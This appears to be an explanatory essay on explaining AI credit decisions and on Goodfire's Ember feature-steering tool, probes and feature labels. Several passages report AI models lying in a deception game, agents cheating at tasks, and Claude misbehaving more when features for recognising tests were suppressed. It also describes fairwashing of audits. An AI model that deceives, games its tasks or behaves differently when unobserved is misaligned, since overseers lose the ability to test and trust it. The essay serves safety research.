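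UK rules do not specifically require lenders to explain how AI judged an applicant, but they do require firms to test their communications with consumers where appropriate. A lender that took that requirement seriously would check whether customers catch planted errors, as the experiment in *Credit where credit is due* did. Lenders have no instruction to do so, since the FCA's summary page for the paper says research notes do not necessarily represent the regulator's position.

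### Explanations built to mislead

An older experiment did use misleading explanations. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which facts a model should use when advising judges on bail. The students agreed that it should leave out race and gender, and most wanted it to consider earlier time in jail and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored earlier time in jail and missed court dates.

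The researchers showed 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9% |
| An explanation that included race, gender and the two welcome facts | 10% |
| An explanation that left out all four | 70% |
| An explanation with the welcome facts but without race or gender | 88% |

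Only about ten students saw each version, so the difference between 70 and 88 percent means little, but the jump from 10 to 70 percent is large even for such small groups. The students had also been warned that the explanations showed only correlations.

All three explanations were sets of rules that gave the same answer as the model in 97 to 99 percent of new cases. An explanation can match a model this closely without being faithful to it, because other facts in a defendant's file carry much of the same information as race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two variables that always have the same value. If the model uses one and the explanation uses the other, their answers agree in every case, but the explanation is wrong about what the model used. A perturbation test would reveal the difference, but the students could not run the model.

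Six more students used an interactive version that let them ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted it. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that the ability to ask your own questions, which someone who receives a letter from a lender lacks, matters a good deal.

The closest recent follow-up, *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026), used only accurate information. It presented 83 people with a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. The model predicted failure for every Black man and a pass for everyone else. One group saw only basic information about the model, the candidate's profile and the prediction. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's data and profiles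 of similar candidates. None of this information revealed what the model relied on. The model's accuracy of 93.7 percent sounds impressive but is lower than the 94.8 percent it would have reached by predicting that everyone would pass.

The group with the most information agreed with the model in 83 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent for the others. The group with the least information was the most likely to notice a problem with race or gender, but only 12 of its 28 members did. Nobody in any group fully worked out the model. A lender could legally do something similar by sending a long letter of true but unhelpful facts.

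### When a clear explanation costs the seller trust

Clear explanations sometimes expose a model's faults. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 818 people, mostly non-experts, explanations of a loan model that favoured men. The main comparison was between six displays of the same information about the model's decisions. The better people understood a display, the more bias they saw and the less they trusted the model.

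This seems to contradict the FCA experiment, where people who learned more about the algorithm objected less. The results probably differ because the faults were different. Most people already believe that a lender should not consider an applicant's sex, just as the law students believed that a bail model should not consider race, so an honest explanation only has to mention that factor for them to object. A rule based on debt collection accounts sounds like ordinary banking, so reading it reassures people even when it leads to a bad decision.

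Both results give a seller reasons to prefer plausible explanations. If the seller names a fault in the model that people would recognise, they trust the seller less. Kaufman and colleagues found two ways to win trust back. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations, and redesigning the display to make the bias less noticeable, without changing the model, raised it by 0.19. Changing a display is usually cheaper than fixing a model.

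In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations could be designed to help people judge a language model's answers to science and maths questions. Half the answers were wrong, and participants mostly could not check them. An explanation arguing that the answer was right raised acceptance of right answers from 61 to 75 percent, but it also raised acceptance of wrong ones from about 53 to 58 percent. When the explanation gave arguments for and against the answer, people accepted 68 percent of right answers and about 47 percent of wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. A lender also has little reason to include arguments against its own decision.

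Palod and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people who saw explanations one at a time rated unfaithful ones just as trustworthy as genuine ones. A refused applicant is in the same position, with one letter and nothing to compare it with.

An applicant can push a lender to keep accurate records by complaining about entries she knows are wrong. She can also reward it for giving reasons she finds acceptable, by trusting it or not contesting the decision. But she has no way to reward it for giving the true reasons. A lender will lose her trust if it names an odd or offensive variable that it used, and may keep her trust if it leaves the variable out.

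### A regulator that sees only a summary

A regulator can ask questions, but may be unable to take in the full answer when a model has hundreds of input variables. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021; revised 2023) studies what a regulator can do with a short summary instead. Blattner and Spiess also ran the test of commercial explanation tools.

The two players are a lender and a regulator. The lender wants the most accurate predictions of who will repay. The regulator wants accuracy too, but in the main example it also wants a smaller difference between the scores of majority and minority applicants. It tries to minimise

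$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-f(x))^2\bigr] + \lambda\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid\text{majority}] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid\text{minority}]\bigr)$$

Here *x* is a borrower's credit file, *f*(*x*) is the model's estimate of the chance that she repays, and *y* is 1 if she repays and 0 if she does not. 𝔼 means the average over borrowers. The first term is the model's prediction error. The second is the gap between the two groups' average scores, multiplied by a number λ that reflects how much the regulator cares about the gap. The lender minimises only the first term.

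The regulator first picks a few variables and decides how the model's scores should vary with them. The lender then builds any model it likes, however complex, as long as the summary, a linear regression of the model's scores on those variables, gives the weights the regulator set.

The lender's best response is to take the model it would have preferred, subtract its summary and add the regulator's:

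$$\hat f(x) = f_L(x) - s_L(x) + s_R(x)$$

*f<sub>L</sub>* is the lender's preferred model, *s<sub>L</sub>* is the summary of that model, and *s<sub>R</sub>* is the summary the regulator requires. The regulator controls whatever the summary covers and the lender controls the rest, so the regulator's choice of variables matters a great deal.

One choice is a general summary, which uses the variables most informative about the model's average behaviour. Many explanation tools aim for something like this. The other is a targeted summary, which uses the variables on which the two sides are most likely to disagree.

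Blattner and colleagues illustrate the difference with a manager who scores job applicants on two facts, whether they have a degree and whether they have gaps in their work history. The company worries that the scores will disadvantage women. About half of applicants have a degree and fewer have gaps, so if the two facts matter equally, the degree explains more of the variation in scores. A general summary will therefore report how the manager treats degrees. But if women have more gaps, the harm comes from how he treats gaps, which the general summary leaves out. A targeted summary would report his treatment of gaps instead.

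The targeted summary is provably the better choice in this kind of conflict. When the concern is a difference between groups, the best variables are those that most accurately predict a person's group, even if others are more informative about repayment.

### What the summaries did to the approval gap

The researchers tried this on credit bureau records of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained the models on 80 percent of the records and tested them on the rest. The lender's complex model was an XGBoost model with 518 variables, and each summary used five. The model approved anyone with at least an 85 percent chance of repaying. None of the models used race or ethnicity as an input.

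| Model | Approval gap, in percentage points | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, with the general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with the targeted summary | 0.04 | 0.1031 |
| Five-variable model, as the lender would build it | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Five-variable model, as the regulator would build it | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

Without restrictions, majority applicants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to be approved. The general summary removed most of that gap and the targeted summary removed nearly all of it. The targeted summary left out three of the general summary's five variables, including the share of a borrower's accounts that had ever been overdue. It replaced them with variables that are more informative about people's access to credit and how they use it, such as their average card limit.

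The last two rows show the alternative, which is to require the lender to use a model simple enough for the regulator to understand completely. The paper's introduction says this reduces the gap by only 1.0 percentage points, but in the paper's results 1.0 is roughly the gap that remains when the regulator designs the simple model. The reduction is about 3.5 points in that case and 2.8 when the lender designs the model. Simple models were less fair and less accurate than the targeted summary, but they were much fairer than the introduction suggests, and the regulator's version was nearly as fair as the general summary.

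The comparison also puts simple models at a disadvantage by limiting them to five variables. An ordinary linear model with all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to that of the unrestricted complex model, so most of the loss in accuracy came from dropping variables. The researchers also tried 10 and 20 variables and reported a similar pattern.

Closing the gap also reduced the complex model's predictive power. With the targeted summary, it had the same error as a model that used only a commercial credit score. Blattner and colleagues describe the loss as small, but a lender that had paid for hundreds of variables might disagree.

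### What the regulator has to know

These results depend on several assumptions, most importantly that somebody computes the summary honestly from the model the lender really uses. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review of the field, describes "fairwashing", in which a firm builds a stand-in model whose predictions are close to those of its unfair model but whose explanations look fair. The review cites a proof that a firm can do this even when the predictions are public, if the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations and does not inspect the model. It also describes experiments in which SHAP and LIME made discriminatory models look fair.

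A regulator can guard against this by obtaining the model and computing the summary itself. That takes staff, data and the legal power to demand the model, and the CFPB has been cutting back its examinations.

The regulator must also know which problem to look for. A summary targeted at racial gaps may miss a model that treats older applicants badly. Even when the regulator knows the problem, it needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Blattner and colleagues had to estimate this from names and addresses, and they combined all minorities into one group. They also assume that the regulator knows as much as the lender about how credit files relate to repayment, though few regulators could claim to.

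In the model, the regulator sets the weights for the chosen variables, which is far more control than US notice rules give anyone. The regulator must also care about the gap, and the CFPB has dropped its effects test.

The lender in the model is also fairly benign, in that it wants accurate predictions and has no wish to harm minority applicants for its own sake. A lender that wanted to harm them could hide the discrimination in the part of its own predictive model that the summary leaves out, as long as the chosen variables did not predict group membership perfectly.

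The regulator may not need a summary. If it is worried about approval rates, it can test the decisions directly, as Bordt and colleagues advise. A summary is more useful for harm that has not happened yet. Blattner and colleagues simulated this with a regulator that worried about losses in a recession. Both the general and the targeted summary made the lender's model more accurate in bad times, cutting its error from 0.178 to about 0.156, but the targeted one was barely better. The variables that predict ordinary defaults were similar to those that identified the people at risk in a recession.

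Unlike an applicant, a regulator that meets these conditions can approve a model because an honest summary shows that it handles the suspected problem acceptably, and reject one that only looks good on average. If regulators asked for targeted summaries, suppliers would have a reason to sell them alongside tools that rank the most important variables overall. But the lender would gain nothing from being open about anything outside the summary. The regulator would also have checked only how the model treats borrowers in general, so a lender could pass and still send an applicant the false letter about her card balances, unless someone also tested the reasons in individual letters.

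## Goodfire's Ember, a steering tool sold to developers

Developers who paid for Ember, a tool made by the startup Goodfire, could run a language model as often as they liked, turn its features up or down, and read the output. Loan applicants, by contrast, cannot rerun a lender's model, and a regulator may see only a summary of it. Ember's users could therefore judge whether the tool improved their product, though it was much harder for them to judge whether the tool's descriptions of the model were true.

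### From launch to withdrawal

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024, according to Contrary Research, which profiles startups for investors. That September the company released a standalone preview, a chat window connected to Meta's Llama 3 8B. Goodfire launched Ember on 23 December 2024. Ember let customers' software send requests to either of two newer Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and specify which features to change. Contrary Research put the price at 35 cents per million tokens (pieces of words) for the smaller model and $1.90 for the larger.

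Goodfire named three early users: the Japanese internet company Rakuten, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Haize Labs, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. It said its partners were raising models' scores on safety benchmarks, looking for new scientific knowledge in specialised models, and studying how models handle personal data, but it did not say which partner was doing which. In the talk *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, Goodfire engineer Bissell (2025) said that Rakuten used Ember to detect personal data in a chatbot and Haize Labs used it to attack models. Rakuten was therefore reading features rather than steering the model.

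In April 2025 Goodfire added a note to the launch announcement that Ember had grown into a platform for many kinds of model. In May it launched a version for images, described in its *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, that let users paint a concept such as a lion's face onto part of a picture. In February 2026 the company put a notice on its older pages that read "Our SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated" but gave no reason. SAE stands for sparse autoencoder, and the API was the interface customers' software used to send requests.

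### How steering works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it changes layer by layer until it can predict the next token. Goodfire took that list from one layer in the middle of the model and trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite it as a weighted sum:

$$x \approx b + h_1 d_1 + h_2 d_2 + \dots + h_n d_n$$

Here *x* is the model's list of numbers, and *b* is a fixed starting point. Each *d* is the direction of one feature, a fixed list as long as *x*, and each *h* is that feature's weight, which is zero when the feature is inactive. Training minimises the squared gap between the two sides plus a penalty on the sum of the weights, which keeps most of them at zero. In the autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B, about 121 features are active at a time, according to Goodfire's model card.

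To steer the model, Ember added a multiple of one direction to the list and let the remaining layers carry on from there:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_k$$

The number α sets the steering strength. When a customer set feature *k* to a chosen value, α was the difference between that value and the feature's current weight. The autoencoder never reproduces *x* perfectly, and Goodfire did not change the part that the autoencoder missed.

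Suppose a very small model represents each token with two numbers, and its autoencoder has three features. The astronomy feature has the direction (1, 0), politeness has (0, 1) and pirate speech has (−0.6, 0.8). The starting point *b* is zero. The model is answering a question about a galaxy, and a developer wants it to talk like a pirate.

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × astronomy | 2 | 0 |
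| 1 × politeness | 0 | 1 |
| Missed by the autoencoder | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Activity before steering | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 × pirate speech | −3 | 4 |
| Activity after steering | −0.9 | 5.1 |

The pirate direction points partly away from astronomy and partly towards politeness. Adding five units of it therefore removes the astronomy feature and makes the model much more polite, though the developer asked for neither. Real models use thousands of numbers, which leaves room for more separate directions, but their autoencoders usually have many more features than numbers, so some directions must overlap.

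Features come without names, so Goodfire collected passages that activated a feature and asked Anthropic's model Claude what they had in common. The company describes this method in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, its account of the 2024 preview. Customers of Ember could search the resulting labels for a useful feature, or compare two sets of example conversations to find features that distinguished them. They could also skip the labels and use Auto Steer, a mode that chose features and strengths from a description of the desired behaviour, according to Goodfire's *Quickstart* guide for new customers.

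### What a successful demonstration proves

Bissell demonstrated Ember by giving a Llama model his email address and telling it to keep the address confidential. The model agreed, then revealed the address as soon as he asked. He selected the word "confidential" in its earlier reply, and Ember listed the features active on that word, including one about sensitive and protected information. He raised that feature by about 60 percent and tried again, and the model refused to give him the address.

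The output had changed as he wanted, at least once. The demonstration did not establish that the feature represented sensitive information, or that the model had leaked the address because the feature was too weak, though a customer watching might conclude both. The feature might make the model more guarded about everything, in which case the label would be too narrow. Or the label might be right, but the model might normally decide whether to reveal an address in some other way. Similarly, doubling a refused applicant's income might get her a loan even if the lender had refused her for late payments.

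An engineer needs to know this to understand why the chatbot leaked addresses, but a developer who only wants the leaks to stop does not, provided the fix works in enough other conversations.

### Steering compared with a plain instruction

Most developers control a language model by prompting it with written instructions or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples. In November 2024 Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* argued that steering can overcome limits of both methods. Changing a prompt to fix one behaviour often breaks another, and fine-tuning requires data, money and skill. Steering needs no examples, and a developer can vary its strength continuously. A company with ten groups of customers could keep one prompt and adjust a few settings for each group. A feature can also trigger a behaviour, so that a customer service agent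 offers a bigger discount when the customer is angry.

Some of these advantages are real. Writing ten good prompts and keeping them up to date is tedious, and a slider is easier to give to users than a text box. Goodfire's example of making answers more concise is weaker, since a prompt can ask for 50 words or 100. The company also presented steering as a supplement to prompting, and advised developers to fine-tune if they wanted to teach a model new facts.

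A month after Ember's launch, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods directly. The researchers took 500 concepts from the labels of published autoencoders for two of Google's Gemma 2 models. With each method, they tried to make the model include a concept in its answers to ordinary requests. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and being fluent. The researchers combined them so that a zero on any one gave zero overall. They also tested how well methods could detect a concept in a text, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

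| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Average difference between texts with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |

Autoencoders did badly at both tasks. A much simpler method, which finds a direction by taking the average difference in activity between two sets of texts, beat them at both. Prompting's lead was also wider on the larger of the two models, where it scored about 1.07 and the autoencoders scored 0.14 to 0.19.

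This was not a test of Ember, which used other models and Goodfire's own autoencoders. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the automatic labels were partly to blame, because they tended to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. Steering a mislabeled feature will not produce the effect its label describes.

Later researchers got better results from autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by matching their activity to the tags, such as "baseball", that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange gave their posts, and chose the best strength for each feature separately. On several of the site's forums, steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though prompting was still better. Because they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags for each forum, they showed that some features steer well, but a customer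 with a particular concept in mind might not find such a feature. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to make a Llama model talk constantly about the tower, similarly found that careful tuning beat what AxBench had led people to expect, but that an instruction in the system prompt worked better still.

Gemma and Llama chat models are heavily trained to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage over steering. The comparison is still fair for most developers, because they can use that advantage. AxBench did not test sliders or triggers, so its results do not undermine Goodfire's case for those. Triggers do not need steering, however. In another of Bissell's demonstrations, Ember detected when a feature related to beverages became active, and the program then inserted a written instruction to recommend Coca-Cola.

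### Side effects

Goodfire's own pirate demonstration went much like the made-up example. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while raising a pirate feature. At a strength of 0.4, the answer had a few touches of pirate speech. At 0.6, it was fully in character and most of its facts were right, though it got the galaxy's size wrong. By 1.0, many facts were wrong and the answer used nautical units such as knots. By 1.4, every factual claim was false. McGrath and colleagues do not know how steering damages the model's recall of facts.

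Claude was rating the answers for coherence and pirate style, with no instruction to check the facts, and it still gave high marks at 1.4. To their credit, McGrath and colleagues published this as a warning about automated scoring, even though Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* says the company used a similar Claude-based score to assess its steering. Customers, too, will notice a side effect only if they measure it or a user complains.

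Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) had already tested for side effects by steering 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. The model kept most of its general knowledge within a moderate range of steering strengths, but beyond that range its test scores fell sharply, sometimes until it was unusable.

Even within the safe range, features had unintended effects. Strengthening one labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the model's gender bias score by 10 percent and its age bias score by 13 percent. A feature for anti-abortion views moved the model's answers about immigration by 21.6 percent, while the feature for immigration itself moved them by only 3.9 percent. Two features related to neutrality, however, reduced all nine kinds of social bias in the test with little loss of ability. The few prompts the researchers tried had side effects comparable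 to those of steering.

Average scores can hide such effects. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering fine-tuned models away from stereotypes mostly suppressed unrelated outputs instead. *SteeringSafety* (2025) describes the same difficulty with safety behaviours, where changing one often changes others.

One of Goodfire's launch claims is doubtful. The company built a version of Llama that detected jailbreaks (attempts to talk it out of its safety rules) and, when it did, turned up a feature for refusing. Goodfire claimed that this could make the model much more resistant "without affecting performance, latency or cost". Steering only when a jailbreak is detected should limit the damage to ordinary conversations, but the announcement gives no figures for performance. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2024 that steering with autoencoder features could improve a safety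 behaviour while harming unrelated abilities.

A seller could test for side effects before offering a feature. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four models and measured whether each feature pushed the output in a consistent direction and how many other features it disturbed. Easily computed statistics, collected before steering, partly predicted both. In one model, the best warning sign was that other features' directions lay close to the feature's own, as in the pirate example. But the useful statistics differed between models, so a seller would have to repeat the work for each model it offered.

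### Whether the labels are true

Goodfire used a fairly demanding test for its labels. It gave a language model a label and four passages, one that activated the feature and three from features with similar labels, and asked the model to pick the passage that matched the label. A label that passes captures something true about when the feature is active, but it may still be wrong about what happens when a customer turns the feature up, because the test doesn't involve steering.

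The company also reported that its labels were weakest for many of the features that most influence the output. These features act on punctuation or on the special tokens that mark the parts of a conversation. Claude tended to label them as features about commas or markers, and missed the information about the context that the model stores at those tokens.

Researchers have documented worse mistakes in other collections. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examined a feature labelled as web development instructions on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, because it responded to one programming language, Dart. Another feature had a label about third-person singular verbs, but it was activated by the word "Hates" in film titles. Both labels were plausible enough that a developer would have had little reason to question them.

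It is hard to say how common such mistakes are. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) analysed cases in which a model trained to describe features had apparently got them wrong. Poor original labels accounted for 43.5 percent of these apparent errors, and the trained model for only 27 percent. These are shares of the apparent errors, so the share of all labels that are wrong could be much lower. An accurate label can still be of little use if it fits many other features equally well, a problem that *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) calls collision. *DECODE* (2026) points out that there is no list of correct labels to check against, and that the measures used instead can give conflicting results for the same label, much as they do for explanations of credit models.

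Labels matter most when someone draws conclusions from them, as users of Goodfire's features have. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes steering features in Llama 3.3 70B that Goodfire had labelled as related to deception and role-play. The model almost always claimed to be conscious when these features were suppressed, and mostly stopped when they were strengthened. This could suggest that the model's usual denials are dishonest if the labels are right, but not if the features do something else, such as making answers more conventional.

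The researchers checked this with a test of truthfulness, on which the model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them strengthened. This partly supports the labels, because there is no obvious reason to expect it if they were false. But DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, put models in a game that rewarded lying and found that features with similar automatic labels about deception were rarely active when the models lied. Steering more than 100 of these features did not stop the lying.

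A second experiment, on insider trading, used the overall pattern of active features instead of their labels. That pattern separated deceptive answers from honest ones. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that the autoencoders had captured something about deception and that the labels pointed to the wrong features. Someone who searched for "deception" and watched the features that came up would have missed most of the lies.

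### Whether the model normally uses the feature

Strengthening a feature shows what it can make a model do, while suppressing it where it is already active shows whether the model normally relies on it.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports suppressing single features in three small models that fall into a narrow vocabulary when asked what fascinates them. One of the autoencoders was Goodfire's for Llama 3.1 8B. In each model, suppressing one feature cut the use of that vocabulary to between 9 and 40 percent of its usual rate. This is good evidence that the models normally used those features, at least for choosing those words.

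The same experiments also show that a label can look correct and still mislead. One feature in Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B was labeled from the passages where it was most active, in which an AI explains that it is only an AI. Without steering, the model made such a disclaimer in 87.5 percent of its answers to questions about its identity. Strengthening the feature made the disclaimers disappear, although a customer would expect more of them. At a medium strength, the model began to sound like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Weakening a feature in one of the Gemma models had a similar effect, and the answers were coherent. The label described where the feature was active, while the effect of steering depended on how much the researchers adjusted it.

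Testing features one at a time can also miss what the model depends on. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed any one of three features in the Qwen model, it still wrote intact recipes and instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three together, it wrote the outline of a recipe with placeholders instead of ingredients. Goodfire had noticed a related pattern in its 2024 preview, where strengthening one feature was usually enough to start a behaviour, but stopping a behaviour often meant suppressing several, perhaps because the model compensated for the loss of the first.

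To test whether any large change to a model's activity would break it, the researchers changed the activity by the same amount in random directions. Their detector for placeholder text flagged 7 of 72 answers with the three features suppressed, but only 6 of 2,400 with random directions. They found the same kind of difference on all three models, including the one with Goodfire's autoencoder. So the directions that autoencoders find have a special role in the model, though their labels may describe that role incorrectly.

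Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) are more pessimistic in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They reproduced Anthropic's basic results on Llama 3.1, but steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and they had trouble telling similar features apart. They recommend that safety work focus on predicting and controlling a model's output instead of interpreting its internal activity. That would suit most of Ember's customers, but it would not help with a model that behaves well in every test and badly afterwards.

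### What paying customers rewarded

A developer who turned up a feature labeled "conciseness" could count the words in the model's answers and stop using the feature if the answers did not get shorter. Customers therefore put some pressure on Goodfire to label features accurately, since the search tool is useless if labels never predict what features do. That pressure applied only to effects that customers measured. If a feature shortened answers by making the model less likely to help, a customer who only counted words would keep paying for it. Auto Steer weakened the pressure further by letting customers get a result without reading a label.

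Steering also shaped how Goodfire trained its autoencoders. For its preview, the company tried training on a wider mix of text. The resulting features were more varied, and many were interpretable, but Goodfire thought they were much less suitable for steering, so it used chat conversations instead. McGrath and colleagues later wrote that steering works better with narrower autoencoders, which have fewer features, whereas detecting things in text probably benefits from broader ones. A safety team looking for unknown faults would presumably prefer broader autoencoders, because it can't tell in advance which features it will need.

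Goodfire also removed features, including those its safety page describes as associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. McGrath and colleagues report that it removed about 30 percent of the features for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. Both figures include dead features, which never become active, so they do not show how many were harmful. Most of the harmful features related to graphic descriptions of crimes, which the autoencoders had learned from the chat conversations.

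This was a reasonable precaution for a product open to the public, because a customer who can weaken a feature for violent content can also strengthen it and make the model produce more. But a company trying to find out why its chatbot had described a crime would presumably not have seen the features most likely to explain it. Safety researchers also most want to study those features, and Goodfire let them apply for access by email and said it evaluated their requests carefully.

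Customers can only judge steering that they know about. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to limit the model's help with building highly capable AI, partly through steering. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic did not notify the affected users. They would have received worse answers with no sign that this was deliberate. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in its *System Card* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that, after protests, the company changed course within 48 hours. Users whose requests trigger the limit now see that an older model is answering them.

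### What safety researchers got from it

Running a 70-billion-parameter model takes expensive hardware. Training an autoencoder for it takes more, along with skills that few research groups have. Goodfire's investors and customers paid for both. Contrary Research reports that more than 200 researchers in 15 countries used the company's tools at a November 2024 event to work on detecting attacks and removing hazardous knowledge from models. Two of the three users named at launch, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, work on safety.

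In January 2025 Goodfire published the autoencoders for both Llama models. This let researchers check Goodfire's work without its permission and keep using the autoencoders after the product closed. In 2026 Neuronpedia still listed the autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran their experiments on the other one. No lender has published anything comparable about how it chooses the reasons it gives applicants for refusing them loans.

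Commercial use may have improved the research too. Goodfire's *[Linkpost] Play with SAEs on Llama 3*, posted when the preview was released, says that building something for people to use had "pushed the quality of what you can do with SAEs up a notch". Goodfire is praising its own product, but the claim is plausible, since people discover effects like the pirate and echo ones by quickly trying hundreds of features.

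AI laboratories have used steering in safety tests, a use no chatbot developer has found for it. In September 2025 Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* described tests done before the model's release. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* explains that certain features became active when the model read emails designed to trick it into blackmail. These features seemed to represent that the situation was artificial and test-like. Researchers suppressed them to see how the model would behave if it was less aware of being tested. It mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it was still at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models.

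Prompting would work poorly here, because telling the model that the situation is real might make it suspicious. Steering's side effects also matter less, because the steered model is used only for testing and never serves customers.

The result depends on what the features represent. If suppressing them also weakened the model's general caution, the extra misbehaviour would be weak evidence of how it acts when it thinks nobody is testing it. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the researchers also used directions derived from pairs of contrasting statements, such as a claim that a scenario was fiction and a claim that it was real. Those directions do not rely on automatic labels, so a wrong label is less likely to explain the result, but the features and the directions could still share a side effect.

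Anthropic has since extended the approach. For Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in April 2026, an automated system sampled transcripts from training and checked them for features related to deception, cheating on tasks and awareness of tests, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the model's system card. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, adds that the company now checks whether the model recognizes tests without saying so, then suppresses that awareness to see what changes. Anthropic has stronger reasons than Ember's customers had to find out whether its labels are right. If it wrongly believed it had switched off a model's awareness of tests, it could release the model without having seen how it behaves outside tests.

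## Goodfire's move to monitoring and to work inside OpenAI

Rakuten, one of Ember's first users, wanted to remove names, addresses and phone numbers from people's messages to its AI agents before any other software processed the text, so Goodfire built a detector for these details. After withdrawing Ember, Goodfire expanded its monitoring work to detect AI agents that cheat at their tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire researchers study its models from inside the company.

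A customer can check a detector much more easily than a feature's label. The customer can run the detector on messages where the personal data is already marked and count how much of that data it finds. A seller whose detector misses too much will presumably lose the sale, so this kind of demand rewards accuracy, though a detector can be accurate without giving a faithful explanation.

### How a probe works

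Rakuten's detector is a probe. Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect examples and label them, in this case by marking which words are personal data.
2. Run the examples through a language model and record its internal activity at one layer. The model itself does not change.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the labels from the recorded activity alone.
4. Choose a threshold, the score above which the probe raises an alarm.

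The classifier can be as simple as a logistic regression, the method some lenders use to score applicants:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1h_1+w_2h_2+\dots+w_nh_n+b)}}$$

Each *h* is one of the numbers recorded for a word, each *w* is a weight learned in training, and *b* is a constant. The result, *p*, is a score between 0 and 1. Goodfire tried this method for Rakuten but got better results from classifiers that combine many decision trees.

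Suppose a customer called Hope Tanaka asks for a refund on a perfume called Paris. The table shows invented scores for four words in her message.

| Word | Personal data? | Score | Alarm if the threshold is 0.6 | Alarm if the threshold is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaka | yes | 0.94 | yes | yes |
| Hope | yes | 0.41 | no | yes |
| Paris | no | 0.52 | no | yes |
| refund | no | 0.03 | no | no |

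The higher threshold misses her first name, while the lower one catches it but also removes the perfume's name, which the agent needs to help her. No threshold gets all four words right, because the probe scores "Paris" above "Hope". Rakuten cared most about not missing anything, which is a reason to choose a low threshold.

The classifier can take as input either the model's raw activity or the weights that a sparse autoencoder gives to its features. With features, a developer can at least look up which ones the classifier relies on and read their labels.

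### What Rakuten bought

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* explains how the two companies built and tested the detector. It had to be cheap enough to run on every message and work in both English and Japanese. Goodfire could not train on real customers' personal data, so it trained the detector on artificial messages. Real messages would therefore differ from the training examples in ways Goodfire could not predict.

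The probe runs on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that runs alongside the one answering Rakuten's customers and processes the same messages. It classifies each token as a name, address, phone number, email address or none of these. Rakuten didn't need to know what the main model would have done with Hope Tanaka's address, and this way of classifying text doesn't show it.

The probe that used autoencoder features found more of the personal data in real messages than probes that used raw activity. The raw-activity probes lost much more accuracy when they moved from artificial messages to real ones. This surprised the researchers because earlier studies had usually found no such advantage. They suggest possible causes, including the unusually large gap between training and real data, the Japanese text, and an autoencoder with fewer features than most.

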